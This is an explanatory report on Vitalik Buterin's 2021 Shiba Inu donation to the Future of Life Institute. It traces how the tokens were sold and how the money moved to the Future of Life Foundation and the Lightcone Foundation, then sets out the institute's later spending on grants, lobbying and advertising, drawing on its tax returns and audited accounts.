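# The Buterin Shiba Inu donation, the Future of Life Institute endowment and the funding of the Future of Life Foundation

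## How the 2021 gift of Shiba Inu tokens became several hundred million dollars

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a large block of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose price had just soared. FLI is a US non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It recorded the coins as worth about $666 million and used them to create a fund for its future work. In 2022 it moved almost all of that money out, partly to two new related organizations, and in March 2026 Buterin publicly criticized the direction FLI had taken.

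Figures for the size of the gift range from $500 million to $670 million. Most are correct, but they measure different things.

### FLI before the gift

Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. According to the *Finances* page on FLI's website, Elon Musk soon afterwards provided seed money for what FLI describes as the world's first academic grant program in AI safety.

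The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stayed small from 2014 to 2020. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* collects the main figures from its Forms 990 since 2014. These are the yearly public returns in which US non-profits report their income, spending, assets, grants and officers' pay to the Internal Revenue Service. FLI's highest annual revenue in that period was $3.3 million, in 2016. In 2020 its revenue was $482,479 and it reported no salaries. It ended that year with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $2.4 million. Its revenue over the seven years totalled about $13.5 million, and in 2021 it received roughly fifty times that amount in contributions alone.

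### Where the tokens came from

Someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu (SHIB) in August 2020, with a supply of one quadrillion coins, and sent half of them to Buterin unsolicited. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?*, traced the reasoning to Ryoshi's "woofpaper", a parody of the white papers in which crypto projects set out their plans. Ryoshi thought the coin would thrive as long as Buterin did not sell. Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...*, retold Buterin's account that the promoters also wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply. Anyone can send tokens to a public Ethereum address, so they could suggest his endorsement without his consent. The makers of at least two other dog-themed coins also sent him tokens.

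One SHIB costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so prices here are per million coins. In the two weeks before 10 May 2021, the price rose by nearly 900 percent to a record of about $38 (CoinDesk, *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens*, 2021), as large exchanges such as Binance and Huobi began to list the coin. At that price, Buterin's half was worth about $19 billion on paper.

Buterin wanted to sell before the bubble burst. He had split the key to the wallet into two 78-digit numbers, one on a paper in his backpack and the other in a closet in Canada, so he phoned his stepmother and had her read out the second. He began selling on 12 May. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens* covers those sales, which involved three dog coins. He took payment in ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, and gave much of it away at once. *How effective altruists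 influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a timeline on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists gifts of 13,292 ETH to GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities, and 500 ETH to the Charter Cities Institute. He gave a further 1,050 ETH, worth about $4.4 million, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, which announced the gift in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021).

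The largest gift that day was 50 trillion SHIB, worth about $1.2 billion at the going price, which Buterin sent to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund that the crypto entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had set up a few weeks earlier. Holders of SHIB could see that a very large seller had arrived, and the price fell by 33 percent. McGregor and colleagues estimate that the coin lost nearly $4 billion in total market value. Two other coins that Buterin donated fell further, Akita Inu by 44 percent and Dogelon Mars by 57 percent. The fund had probably sold little or nothing by then, and Nailwal was still promising holders that it would act responsibly.

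Four days later, on Sunday 16 May, Buterin destroyed most of his remaining SHIB by sending more than 410 trillion tokens, worth $6.7 billion at market price, to an address from which nobody can retrieve them. In a note attached to another transaction, he wrote that he did not want the power that came with such a holding, and that makers of coins should give them to charities directly. This time the price hardly moved. CoinDesk recorded a small rise and then a slide to about $16 per million tokens.

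### The gift to FLI

The same note contains the first sign of the FLI donation. Buterin wrote that he was destroying 90 percent of his remaining SHIB and would send the other 10 percent to a charity, "not yet decided", with values like CryptoRelief's but a longer-term outlook. He did not name FLI. By June, FLI was announcing a $25 million grants program and thanking Buterin and "the Shiba Inu Community" for making it possible. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) led with this news. The transfer therefore very probably happened between 16 May and the end of June 2021.

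FLI gave neither the date nor the number of coins in that announcement, but the number can be estimated from Buterin's note. If 410 trillion was 90 percent of his remaining holding, the last 10 percent was about 46 trillion. This fits his later account that he gave half of his coins to CryptoRelief and half to FLI, though that account leaves out the coins he destroyed. It also fits the total of $665.8 million in FLI's books, which would value 46 trillion coins at a little under $15 per million. That is slightly below the price on the day after the burn, so a date in the second half of May is more likely than one late in June. Confirming the number and date would require checking Ethereum's public ledger, where the transfer must appear.

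The three blocks of 50 trillion, 410 trillion and 46 trillion coins already add up to slightly more than half a quadrillion. So Buterin can have sold only a very small part of his SHIB himself, and most of the ether he gave away in May probably came from the other dog coins.

### Why the market price overstated the gift

Buterin expected FLI to get $10–25 million for the coins, between 1.5 and 4 percent of the value FLI recorded for them.

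The market price of a coin is the price of its latest trade, and that trade is usually small. Someone selling a huge block uses up buyers' best offers first and then has to accept lower ones, so the price falls as they sell. How fast it falls depends on the market's liquidity, meaning how much money buyers have ready near the current price.

On Uniswap, the automated exchange where SHIB's creator had placed the other half of the supply, the effect follows from a formula. Traders there swap against a pool that holds two currencies, and in the standard design the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. Suppose a pool holds *x* coins and *y* dollars' worth of ether. The market price is *y*/*x*. Someone who sells *s* coins into the pool receives, before fees,

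*y* × *s* / (*x* + *s*).

For a small sale this is nearly the market price times the number of coins. For a large sale it approaches but never exceeds *y*, the total ether in the pool. For example, if a hypothetical pool contains 10 trillion coins and $20 million of ether, the price is $2 per million coins. A holder of 50 trillion coins has $100 million on paper but would receive only $16.7 million by selling them all at once.

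A seller can do much better than this by selling slowly, because new buyers arrive, other traders add to the pool, and order books on other exchanges absorb some of the sales. In May 2021, Kris Marszalek, then the head of the exchange Crypto.com, advised CryptoRelief to sell gradually to avoid a panic. He thought that SHIB's market could not absorb 50 trillion coins and that the real dollar amount would probably be much lower than the headline figure. The fund's spokesperson was more hopeful and expected "a sizeable chunk" of the $1.2 billion.

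FLI does not appear to have disclosed who sold the coins, on which exchanges or over what period. In its June 2021 announcement, it said it would pay its grants in US dollars and other ordinary money, not in cryptocurrency, but it did not describe a sale or give a total for the gift. The only sum in the announcement was $25 million over several years, which was also the top of the range Buterin had expected for the entire donation. FLI held about twenty times that amount, but a reader that summer had little reason to suspect it.

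### Reconciling the figures

FLI's 2021 tax return shows the result of the sale but not the method. The table runs from what FLI had at the start of the year to what it had at the end. All the amounts come from the ProPublica figures except the $665.8 million for the coins, which is the number usually quoted for the gift. The line for other donations is total contributions of $670.5 million minus that number.

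| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2021 | 2.4 |
| Shiba Inu coins, at their value on receipt | 665.8 |
| Other contributions | 4.7 |
| Investment income | 2.6 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −123.6 |
| Expenses | −16.1 |
| Other changes (a remainder, not itemized) | 1.2 |
| **Net assets at the end of 2021** | **537.1** |

(Rounding accounts for a difference of 0.1.)

The $665.8 million is the number of coins multiplied by their market price when FLI received them, because US non-profits record gifts of property at their market value on receipt. Nobody ever paid that amount. The $670.5 million adds everything FLI received from other donors that year. The $537.1 million is a balance on a particular date, after a year's spending, and includes the small sum FLI already owned.

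The amount FLI received for the coins has to be inferred. If the $123.6 million loss came entirely from selling them below their booked value of $665.8 million, FLI received about $542 million. That would be a loss of 19 percent against the booked value, while Buterin had expected a loss of 96 percent or more.

That estimate could be too low or too high. The loss could include other investments that FLI bought with the proceeds and sold for less, in which case the coins fetched more. Or FLI may still have held some coins at the end of the year. In 2022 it reported a further loss of $90.0 million on sales of assets, which the summary data does not break down. If all of that also came from leftover coins, the proceeds would fall to about $450 million. Buterin's "roughly $500 million", which he gave from memory five years later, is in the middle of this range.

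Press reports disagree about who cashed out the $500 million. Malwa understood Buterin to mean that FLI alone did, and that CryptoRelief got a similar amount from its half, for a total of about $1 billion. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) says FLI and CryptoRelief converted nearly $500 million between them. A third article, *Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift*, rejects the claim about FLI and, citing the crypto news site DL News, attributes sales of about $463.9 million to CryptoRelief, which worked through the trading firm Wintermute.

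FLI's return shows that Malwa's reading is correct. If $500 million were the joint total and CryptoRelief took $463.9 million of it, only $36 million would remain for FLI. That could not explain how FLI began the year with $2.4 million, received less than $5 million from everyone else, and ended with $537 million. Unsold coins cannot explain the difference either, because FLI lost $123.6 million on sales, so it must have sold coins with a booked value of at least that much during the year, and in 2022 it had hundreds of millions of dollars to pass on. The DL News figure may be accurate for CryptoRelief, but it does not show what FLI received. The two amounts together come to the billion dollars that Malwa reported.

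CryptoRelief realized 39 percent of its gift's headline value and FLI about 81 percent, but most of that gap comes from valuing the gifts on different dates. CryptoRelief's $1.2 billion figure used a price of $24 per million coins, from before the crash that the donation set off, while FLI booked its coins at under $15. CryptoRelief got about $9 per million coins and FLI about $12. Both got far more than Buterin had thought possible.

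### The terms

The Future of Life Institute calls the gift "unconditional" and states that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. In a post of 13 March 2026, which EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* summarizes, Buterin also denied any part in running the organization and objected to being linked to its policy work because of the money.

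Before the donation, FLI showed Buterin a roadmap that covered all the major existential risks, along with what he called "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives", the latter meaning efforts to help people reason better and find out what is true. The program that FLI announced in June 2021 was similarly broad, covering nuclear war, engineered pandemics and international cooperation as well as AI. The roadmap was not a condition of the gift, however, so Buterin could complain if FLI changed course but had no means of stopping it.

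The same freedom affects what "endowment" means here. An endowment is money that an organization keeps and invests to pay for future work. In the strict sense, the donor requires this, and the organization may not simply spend the principal. FLI says only that part of Buterin's gift "serves as an endowment", and elsewhere calls the money "funds functioning as an endowment", the accountants' term for a reserve that a board has chosen to set aside. The board can also decide to spend such a reserve or give it to another organization, as FLI's board did with almost all of the money in 2022.

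## How the money moved to the Future of Life Foundation and the Lightcone Foundation

FLI began 2022 with net assets of $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million. During the year it gave away $372.7 million and lost $150.8 million on investments. Half of the grant money went to two new organizations run by FLI's directors, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) and the Lightcone Foundation. Nearly all of the other half, about $181 million, went to recipients not named in the published grant data.

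### The 2022 accounts

The amounts below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* in the German parliament's lobby register. The split of the investment loss uses the figure for asset sales on ProPublica.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of 2022 | 537.1 |
| Dividends and interest | 4.4 |
| Donations | 0.02 |
| Grants | −372.7 |
| Running costs | −6.3 |
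| Losses on investments sold | −90.0 |
| Losses on investments not sold | −60.8 |
| **Net assets at the end of 2022** | **11.6** |

FLI does not itemize its investments in these accounts. Most were probably listed securities (shares, bonds and funds that trade on an exchange), because FLI gave $112.6 million of them to the Lightcone Foundation that year. FLI had only $28,400 in digital assets at the end of 2022, so any Shiba Inu coins left from 2021 were gone by then.

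The loss was 28 percent of the opening balance. US shares lost about 18 percent in 2022, counting dividends, so FLI did worse than a US stock index fund would have. A portfolio heavy in technology shares could have lost that much, and so could an ordinary one with some leftover cryptocurrency.

The $60.8 million is a paper loss, meaning that the investments had fallen in value but FLI had not sold them. FLI had only $11.4 million of investments left at the end of the year, too little to explain a loss of that size, so most of the loss was probably on securities that FLI gave away after they had fallen.

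The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists much smaller sums for the year, with income of about $10,000, spending of $4.4 million on FLI's activities, and the endowment covering the gap. In the introduction, FLI mentioned "a major organizational restructuring" but did not mention either of the new foundations, and it omitted the transfers from the finances page.

### The two new foundations

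FLI gave FLF $25,025,000 to start up. According to FLF's 2022 Form 990 data, republished on the site Siviq, FLF spent nothing that year and kept the whole sum in cash and savings to pay for research and operations starting in 2023. FLF is a Washington, DC corporation with an office address in Campbell, California.

The Lightcone Foundation received far more, at $162,587,667. It has no connection with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. According to the foundation's 2022 tax return, also on Siviq, $112.6 million of the money came as listed securities in two transfers, which leaves $50.0 million in cash. The foundation, which had no employees, then earned $0.8 million in investment income, had $5.6 million in unrealized losses and made one grant of $10 million. It finished the year with $147.7 million, of which $129.5 million was in listed securities, $11.6 million in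 stakes in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds.

Lightcone is a Nevada non-profit with four directors: Max Tegmark (president), Anthony Aguirre (secretary), Meia Chita-Tegmark (treasurer, married to Tegmark) and Jaan Tallinn. In 2022 the same four made up FLF's board, and together with Viktoriya Krakovna they made up FLI's. Aguirre took over from Tegmark as FLF's president at the end of October that year.

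Organizations must report on Form 990 how many of their directors are independent. Broadly, a director employed by the organization or a related one doesn't count. FLF counted all four of these people as independent, while Lightcone counted only one. Lightcone's answer looks right, because FLI paid Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark in 2022.

Lightcone also reported no endowment, not even a board-designated one. It classed its entire $147.7 million as subject to donor restrictions. Buterin had attached no restrictions to his donation, and FLI was Lightcone's only donor in 2022, so any restriction presumably came from FLI.

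### Supporting organizations

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A private foundation must pay out roughly 5 percent of its assets each year, owes tax on its investment income, and may not do most kinds of business with its insiders. Donors also get less generous tax deductions for giving to one.

A donation-funded charity usually avoids being classed as a private foundation by having many donors. Normally at least a third of its support over five years must come from the public, and gifts from any one private donor count only up to 2 percent of the total. FLF had one large backer, so only $500,718 of the $25.0 million in support on its first return counted as public. It did not have to pass the test yet, because new charities are exempt for their first five years. Buterin's gift would have sharply lowered FLI's public share in the same way.

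A supporting organization can qualify as a public charity without a broad base of donors, because it exists to support a named public charity that has one. In a Type II supporting organization, the same people control both organizations. Lightcone is a Type II supporting organization of FLF, and so, since the restructuring, is FLI. FLI's mission statement in its 2024 return, which Siviq reproduces, begins "to support the Future of Life Foundation". On paper, the older and much better-known institute serves the foundation that it set up with its own money. FLI has not explained the arrangement in its accounts, but the most likely reason is that it lets FLI and Lightcone avoid private-foundation status while relying on a single donor's gift.

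Lightcone can support FLF without giving it money. Lightcone reported its $10 million grant to a community foundation in 2022 as support for FLF, on the grounds that FLF and Lightcone have the same mission. The rules also allow a supporting organization to fund another one that supports the same charity, so Lightcone can give money to FLI.

FLF is the weak point because FLI and Lightcone both need it to be a public charity. If 2022 counts as FLF's first year, its grace period ends with 2026, and after that it has to show public support of its own. The 2 percent limit also applies to gifts from supporting organizations, so money from FLI or Lightcone will do little to help FLF pass the public support test.

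### Who received the rest of the 2022 grants

FLI's list of US grants for 2022 can be rebuilt from sites that compile tax data to help charities find funders, but the dates on those sites are unreliable. Kindora dates the $162.6 million for Lightcone to 2025, although Lightcone reported exactly the same sum as income for 2022. Grantable does not date individual grants before 2024, but it counts three grants in 2021, five in 2022, four in 2023 and twelve in 2024. The total of 24 matches the number on Kindora's list.

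FLI's 2024 return lists the twelve grants from that year. Grantable reports that FLI's US giving fell by 29.7 percent from 2023 to 2024, which implies $8.9 million in 2023. Four of the remaining grants add up to that amount, including another $6.5 million for Lightcone. Three more very probably date from 2021, because they total $13.4 million and Intellispect reports $13.9 million in FLI grants for 2019 to 2021. That leaves five for 2022.

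| Recipient in 2022 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | 162.6 |
| Future of Life Foundation | 25.0 |
| Improve the News Foundation | 3.0 |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | 1.1 |
| Good Ventures Foundation | 0.2 |
| Not identified | 180.9 |
| **Total grants** | **372.7** |

(Rounding accounts for a difference of 0.1.)

Grantable's chart of FLI's yearly giving, which peaks at $79 million, supports the figures for the five. Without the securities that went to Lightcone, they total $79.3 million, so Grantable evidently counts only cash.

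According to one report, most of the money went into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity (the sponsor). The donor gives the money permanently and then recommends grants from it, which the sponsor nearly always makes. The sponsor reports its grants to the tax authorities in a single list, without linking them to accounts, so outsiders cannot tell which donor funded which grant. Federal law sets no deadline for spending the money.

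Both FLI and Lightcone use such funds. Lightcone's $10 million grant in 2022 went into one it had set up at Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and FLI had given the same sponsor $10 million in 2021. FLI's 2022 annual report lists $1 million for the Foresight Institute, $450,000 for the University of California, Berkeley and $170,000 for the University of Southern California as FLI's own grants, but labels each sum "amount recommended". None of the three is among the five US recipients of 2022, so FLI very probably paid them through its account at Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

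However, the identified payments to that sponsor are far too small to be most of the money. They total $30.8 million from 2021 to 2024, excluding a $2.5 million grant that FLI made in 2024 for named projects. Even if the whole unidentified $180.9 million went into a donor-advised fund, such funds would have received only 51 percent of what FLI gave away in 2022, counting Lightcone's $10 million.

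A grant abroad fits the evidence better. US charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule, by region and without the recipients' names, so a large one would be missing from lists like Kindora's. Lightcone's 2022 return lists seven related organizations, including Future of Life Institute Europe, a grantmaker in Geneva. It is an obvious candidate for the recipient, but no published figure connects it with the money.

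The recipient could still have been a US donor-advised fund if FLI paid it entirely in securities, because a site that records only the cash part of each grant might omit such a gift. FLI's paper losses make this a little more likely. If the $112.6 million for Lightcone was the only large gift of securities, those securities had lost around 35 percent of their purchase price. If the other $180.9 million was in securities too, the average loss was about 17 percent, much closer to the market's. FLI's full return for 2022 lists US and foreign grants separately, and could be used to tell which explanation is right.

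### The Lightcone Foundation as FLI's funder

FLI had given away almost everything, so it soon needed money again, and Lightcone provided it. The table shows the payments in each direction, in millions of dollars.

| Year | FLI to Lightcone | Lightcone to FLI | All donations to FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 162.6 | none | 0.02 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 4.25 | 4.87 |
| 2024 | none | 21.05 | 21.14 |
| 2025 | none reported | 45.20 | 45.23 |

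Kindora lists the grants of $4.25 million and $21.05 million under 2026, but FLI received them in 2023 and 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* reports gifts of investments of exactly $4,250,000 in 2023 and $21,050,000 in 2024. So Lightcone paid in securities, and FLI sold them as it needed cash. For 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* lists Lightcone as the source of $45,197,838.

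Over the three years, Lightcone supplied $70.5 million, or 99 percent of all donations to FLI. All other donors together gave about $750,000. FLI also no longer keeps a substantial reserve. Its net assets at the end of 2025 were $4.3 million, about five weeks of spending at that year's rate.

Apart from the first $10 million, Kindora lists nine Lightcone grants totaling $46.0 million, which must date from 2023 and 2024. FLI received $25.3 million of this and Silicon Valley Community Foundation received $10.8 million. The remaining $9.9 million went to the Improve the News Foundation, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Civil Liberties Foundation, all of which Lightcone had named as related organizations in 2022. None of the grants went to FLF, the charity that Lightcone exists to support.

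Kindora also lists Lightcone's assets as $174.4 million and its expenses as $34.1 million, and dates both to 2026. The expenses are almost certainly from 2024, because the grants from both years, excluding the $21.05 million for FLI, total less than $25 million. The $174.4 million is therefore the balance at the end of 2024.

That is $26.7 million more than Lightcone had two years earlier, although it had given away $46.0 million and received only $6.5 million from FLI. It therefore gained about $66 million from investments or other donors, which is 45 percent of its assets at the end of 2022. US shares returned more than 50 percent over the same two years, so investment returns alone could account for the gain. A large new gift in 2024 is unlikely, because Lightcone's revenue that year, which excludes paper gains, was only $9.7 million.

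The 2025 grant to FLI used about a quarter of the $174.4 million. At that pace, without investment gains or new donations, the fund would last about four years from the end of 2024, even if Lightcone made no other grants.

### What FLF has received

FLI's grants were too small to support the circulating claim that it gave FLF $58.8 million between 2022 and 2024. After the initial $25.0 million in 2022, FLI made grants of $9.2 million to all organizations in 2023. An earlier version of the accounts gave $9.9 million because it included $0.7 million of contracts and awards. In 2024 the total was $7.5 million, including awards to individuals. FLF is not among the US recipients in 2023 or 2024.

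The number probably comes from the part of Form 990 where a supporting organization reports how much support it provided. For 2024, FLI entered $17,399,051 there as support for FLF, but that was its total spending for the year, including salaries, advertising and grants to other charities. Adding FLI's total spending for 2023, $16.3 million, and the $25.0 million from 2022 gives $58.7 million. If the figure was calculated this way, more than half of it never reached FLF.

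FLF's actual income after 2022 is hard to establish because neither Siviq nor *Future of Life Foundation*, a profile on Holdings, another site that collects charity records, has a later return. FLF may have filed returns that these sites don't have. Siviq's latest return for Lightcone is also from 2022, but Kindora has newer figures.

The only indication of FLF's total funding comes from Impala, another grants database, which lists FLI's $25 million as 32 percent of the funding it has recorded for FLF. That implies a total of about $78 million. Apart from $100,000 that came through the donation platform Every.org, Impala does not publicly name the sources of the rest. The estimate is weak because such databases can count a grant twice or assign it to the wrong organization.

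If it is roughly right, about $53 million came from elsewhere. Lightcone made no direct grants to FLF up to 2024. The $30.8 million that FLI and Lightcone had paid into Silicon Valley Community Foundation by then would not have been enough, even if all of it had gone on to FLF. The money could have come from new donors or from whoever received the unidentified $180.9 million.

FLI's accounts for 2025 record shared costs with FLF but no grant to it. At the end of the year, FLF owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other expenses that FLI had paid on its behalf, and FLI owed FLF $430,343 for consultants.

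## What the money has paid for

From 2021 to 2025 FLI spent about $102 million, almost half of it in 2025. This excludes the $372.7 million it gave away in 2022. FLI first announced the gift as money for research grants and fellowships. FLI still funds those, but now also spends heavily on advertising, policy work and grants to projects that try to reach the public.

### Spending by year and type

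The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The totals up to 2024 come from ProPublica, and the 2023 and 2024 grants come from the Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. The grants listed for 2021 are the three that very probably date from that year.

| Year | Total | Grants to organizations | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.1 | 13.4 or more | 2.7 or less |
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 6.3 |
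| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 |

Transfers to related organizations make up most of the Future of Life Institute's 2022 spending. Smaller transfers also inflate the totals for 2021, when $10 million went to Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and 2023, when $6.5 million went to Lightcone. Without those payments, the institute spent $6.1 million in 2021 and $9.8 million in 2023, so spending was already growing fast before 2025, although the totals look flat.

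The next table compares the last two years by type, in millions. The 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's audited accounts, and the 2024 figures are from its tax return on Siviq, regrouped to match the 2025 categories.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to organizations | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Contracts, awards and professional fees | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Advertising, media and outreach | 1.9 | 5.8 |
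| Staff | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Travel and events | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **17.4** | **46.2** |

(Rounding accounts for a difference of 0.1.)

Grants account for $19.5 million of the $28.8 million increase, or about two-thirds. Advertising and outreach account for $3.9 million, and contracts and fees for $2.9 million.

Staff costs grew more slowly. The highest-paid employee in 2024 was Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, who received $513,622 including benefits. In 2025 FLI paid $470,826 in salary to one board member, presumably Aguirre, and $333,185 in consulting fees to a board member not named in the accounts.

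### Who received the 2025 grants

FLI has identified only some of the recipients of the $26.7 million. Its *2025 Grants* highlights eight awards without giving amounts. Two are general support for organizations that work directly on AI risk: CARMA, which does research and advocacy, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). A third funds the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy, and a fourth funds the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program, which develops hopeful visions of the future.

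The other four try to reach the public or a particular community. HITRECORD, actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's production company, is making online content about AI risks. "Unmasking AI" examines the AI industry and its relationship with governments. "Organized Intelligence" is a faith-based initiative in Utah, and "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" comes from an institute that studies marriage and child well-being.

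FLI made many more grants that year through open calls for proposals. One call, for projects that educate and involve the public, closed in March 2025, and FLI announced its decisions in June, according to the grants directory Granted AI. That timing fits the rise in spending, but FLI has not explained the rise or said how much it awarded through each call.

Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025) records the only available amount, a grant of $80,300, or 0.3 percent of the year's total. The grant may not belong in that total, because FLI labels it "amount recommended", as it did the 2022 grants that it very probably paid through Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

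Most of the money probably went to organizations outside the group. A large grant to a related organization should appear in the 2025 accounts, in the note on dealings with such organizations, but the only grants listed there are those FLI received from Lightcone. FLI's tax return for 2025 must list every US organization that received more than $5,000, so it should show where most of the money went, unless FLI again sent a large share through a sponsor.

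### Research grants and fellowships

FLI planned two kinds of award for the $25 million program it announced in June 2021. It said Shiba Inu Grants would pay for projects in research, education and other useful work, and Vitalik Buterin Fellowships would bring new people into the field. The planned fellowships ranged from high school summer programs to three-year postdoctoral posts in AI safety.

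FLI was still taking applications for the PhD fellowship in November 2025. Granted AI lists the terms as five years of tuition and fees plus a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, which adds up to $200,000 in stipend per student. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) names four new fellows, the PhD students Luke Bailey and Angira Sharma and the postdocs Ekdeep Singh Lubana and Nandi Schoots.

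It is hard to tell how much of the $25 million FLI has spent. The fellowships pay university fees, but none of the twelve US organizations on FLI's 2024 grant list is a university. A grant of $109,564 to the University of Virginia, for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of advanced AI, appears in the annual report but not on that list. Silicon Valley Community Foundation may have paid for the fellowships and the Virginia grant with money that FLI or Lightcone had given it earlier. If so, FLI's yearly spending figures omit part of what Buterin's gift pays for.

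FLI also funds a program of research on the effects of nuclear war. Future of Life Institute's *Grant Programs* dates the program to 2022. In 2024, FLI paid $619,861 towards it through the charity CAF America, plus part of a $2.5 million grant to Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

The two largest awards in FLI's 2024 annual report went to institutions. IASEAI received $1.85 million, and the Federation of American Scientists received $1.5 million to study how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological engineering and cybersecurity. The tax return lists smaller sums, $1.5 million for IASEAI and $750,000 for the federation. The federation's project lasts 18 months, so FLI probably reported the full award in the annual report and the first half of it in the tax return.

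The smallest grants have the most visible results. In July 2024, FLI announced 16 grants of $15,000 each, for a total of $240,000 (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Ten paid for papers on how AI could affect poverty, health, energy and climate, with topics such as maternal mortality and labor markets. Six paid for designs of global institutions to govern AI, including a "CERN for AI" modeled on the European physics laboratory. Most of the papers are on FLI's website. FLI also funded a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University.

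The annual report names the fellowship recipients but doesn't list their publications. FLI offers little basis for judging what the program has achieved per dollar, though some fellows may have done important work.

### Lobbying, advertising and "Protect What's Human"

FLI reported lobbying costs of $89,004 in 2021, $293,683 in 2022, $377,752 in 2023 and $401,201 in 2024. The 2024 amount was 2.3 percent of FLI's spending that year and below its legal limit of $1 million.

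FLI's reported lobbying spending covers only a small part of its policy work, because US tax law counts only attempts to influence specific legislation as lobbying. Research, general advice to officials and most public education do not count. In 2024, for instance, FLI paid the law firm Dentons $439,130 for "strategic and lobbying consulting" but reported only $277,827 in fees to outside lobbyists, so some of Dentons' work evidently did not count as lobbying.

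FLI's annual report and tax return give different figures for its 2024 policy spending. The annual report lists $5.3 million for policy research and advocacy and $2.1 million for education and outreach. The tax return lists $3.0 million for policy and $3.9 million for outreach. The outreach figures differ by $1.86 million, almost exactly what FLI spent on advertising that year. FLI probably counted the advertising as policy work in the annual report and as education in the tax return.

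That year's policy spending had mixed results. FLI had worked for years on the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and it built a website that helps people navigate the law. FLI says it helped shape the act, but many other groups tried to as well, and no one can tell from spending figures how much influence each had. In California, FLI backed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, but the governor vetoed it. FLI also published its first AI Safety Index, in which outside experts graded six companies, and campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

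FLI's spending on advertising has grown much faster than its spending on lobbying. It spent $1.9 million on advertising in 2024 and $5.8 million on marketing and communications, which may be a slightly broader category, in 2025. It then announced a single campaign that could cost more than that $5.8 million.

The campaign, "Protect What's Human", began on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes 60-second advertisements from the campaign. In one, a narrator asks whether children will grow up with real friends and teachers, and adds that machines cannot raise them. Another includes the line "our hands built America" and ends with a call to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, has endorsed the campaign.

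The campaign that Combs calls an $8 million blitz may cost less. The press release *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) says that FLI "could spend up to $8 million" and would begin with a six- to seven-figure sum in each state, which implies at least $500,000 in total at the start. The full $8 million would be more than FLI gave to all other organizations in 2024.

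Very little of this is likely to be reported as lobbying. An appeal to the public normally counts only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a side on it and urges people to act. The advertisements Combs describes call for regulation in general. This matters because FLI's limit on lobbying through appeals to the public was only $250,000 in 2024.

### The Future of Life Foundation's spending

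FLF's spending is much harder to trace than FLI's. FLF spent none of its $25.0 million in 2022, and the clearest later evidence of spending is the $959,308 it owed FLI at the end of 2025 for payroll and other costs. FLI's payroll was $5.0 million for more than 35 full-time staff, or roughly $140,000 each. At that rate, FLF's debt would cover six or seven people for a year. FLF's actual staff could be larger, since it may have repaid other costs during the year or employed people directly. It could be smaller if the debt had built up over several years.

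FLF exists to help start new organizations, and FLI's accounts contain two possible examples, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. Wise Ancestors combines genome sequencing and Indigenous knowledge to protect species, and the Windfall Trust works on sharing the economic gains from AI. Aguirre, who became FLF's president in 2022, sits on both boards, but the accounts do not show whether FLF funded either organization. FLI paid for a Wise Ancestors pilot in 2021, before FLF existed, according to Future of Life Institute's *2021 Grants*, and gave the organization another $169,000 in 2024.

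### The Lightcone Foundation's other recipients

Besides its grants to FLI, Lightcone gave away $20.7 million in 2023 and 2024. More than half went to Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and outsiders probably cannot trace it further. The rest went to three related organizations.

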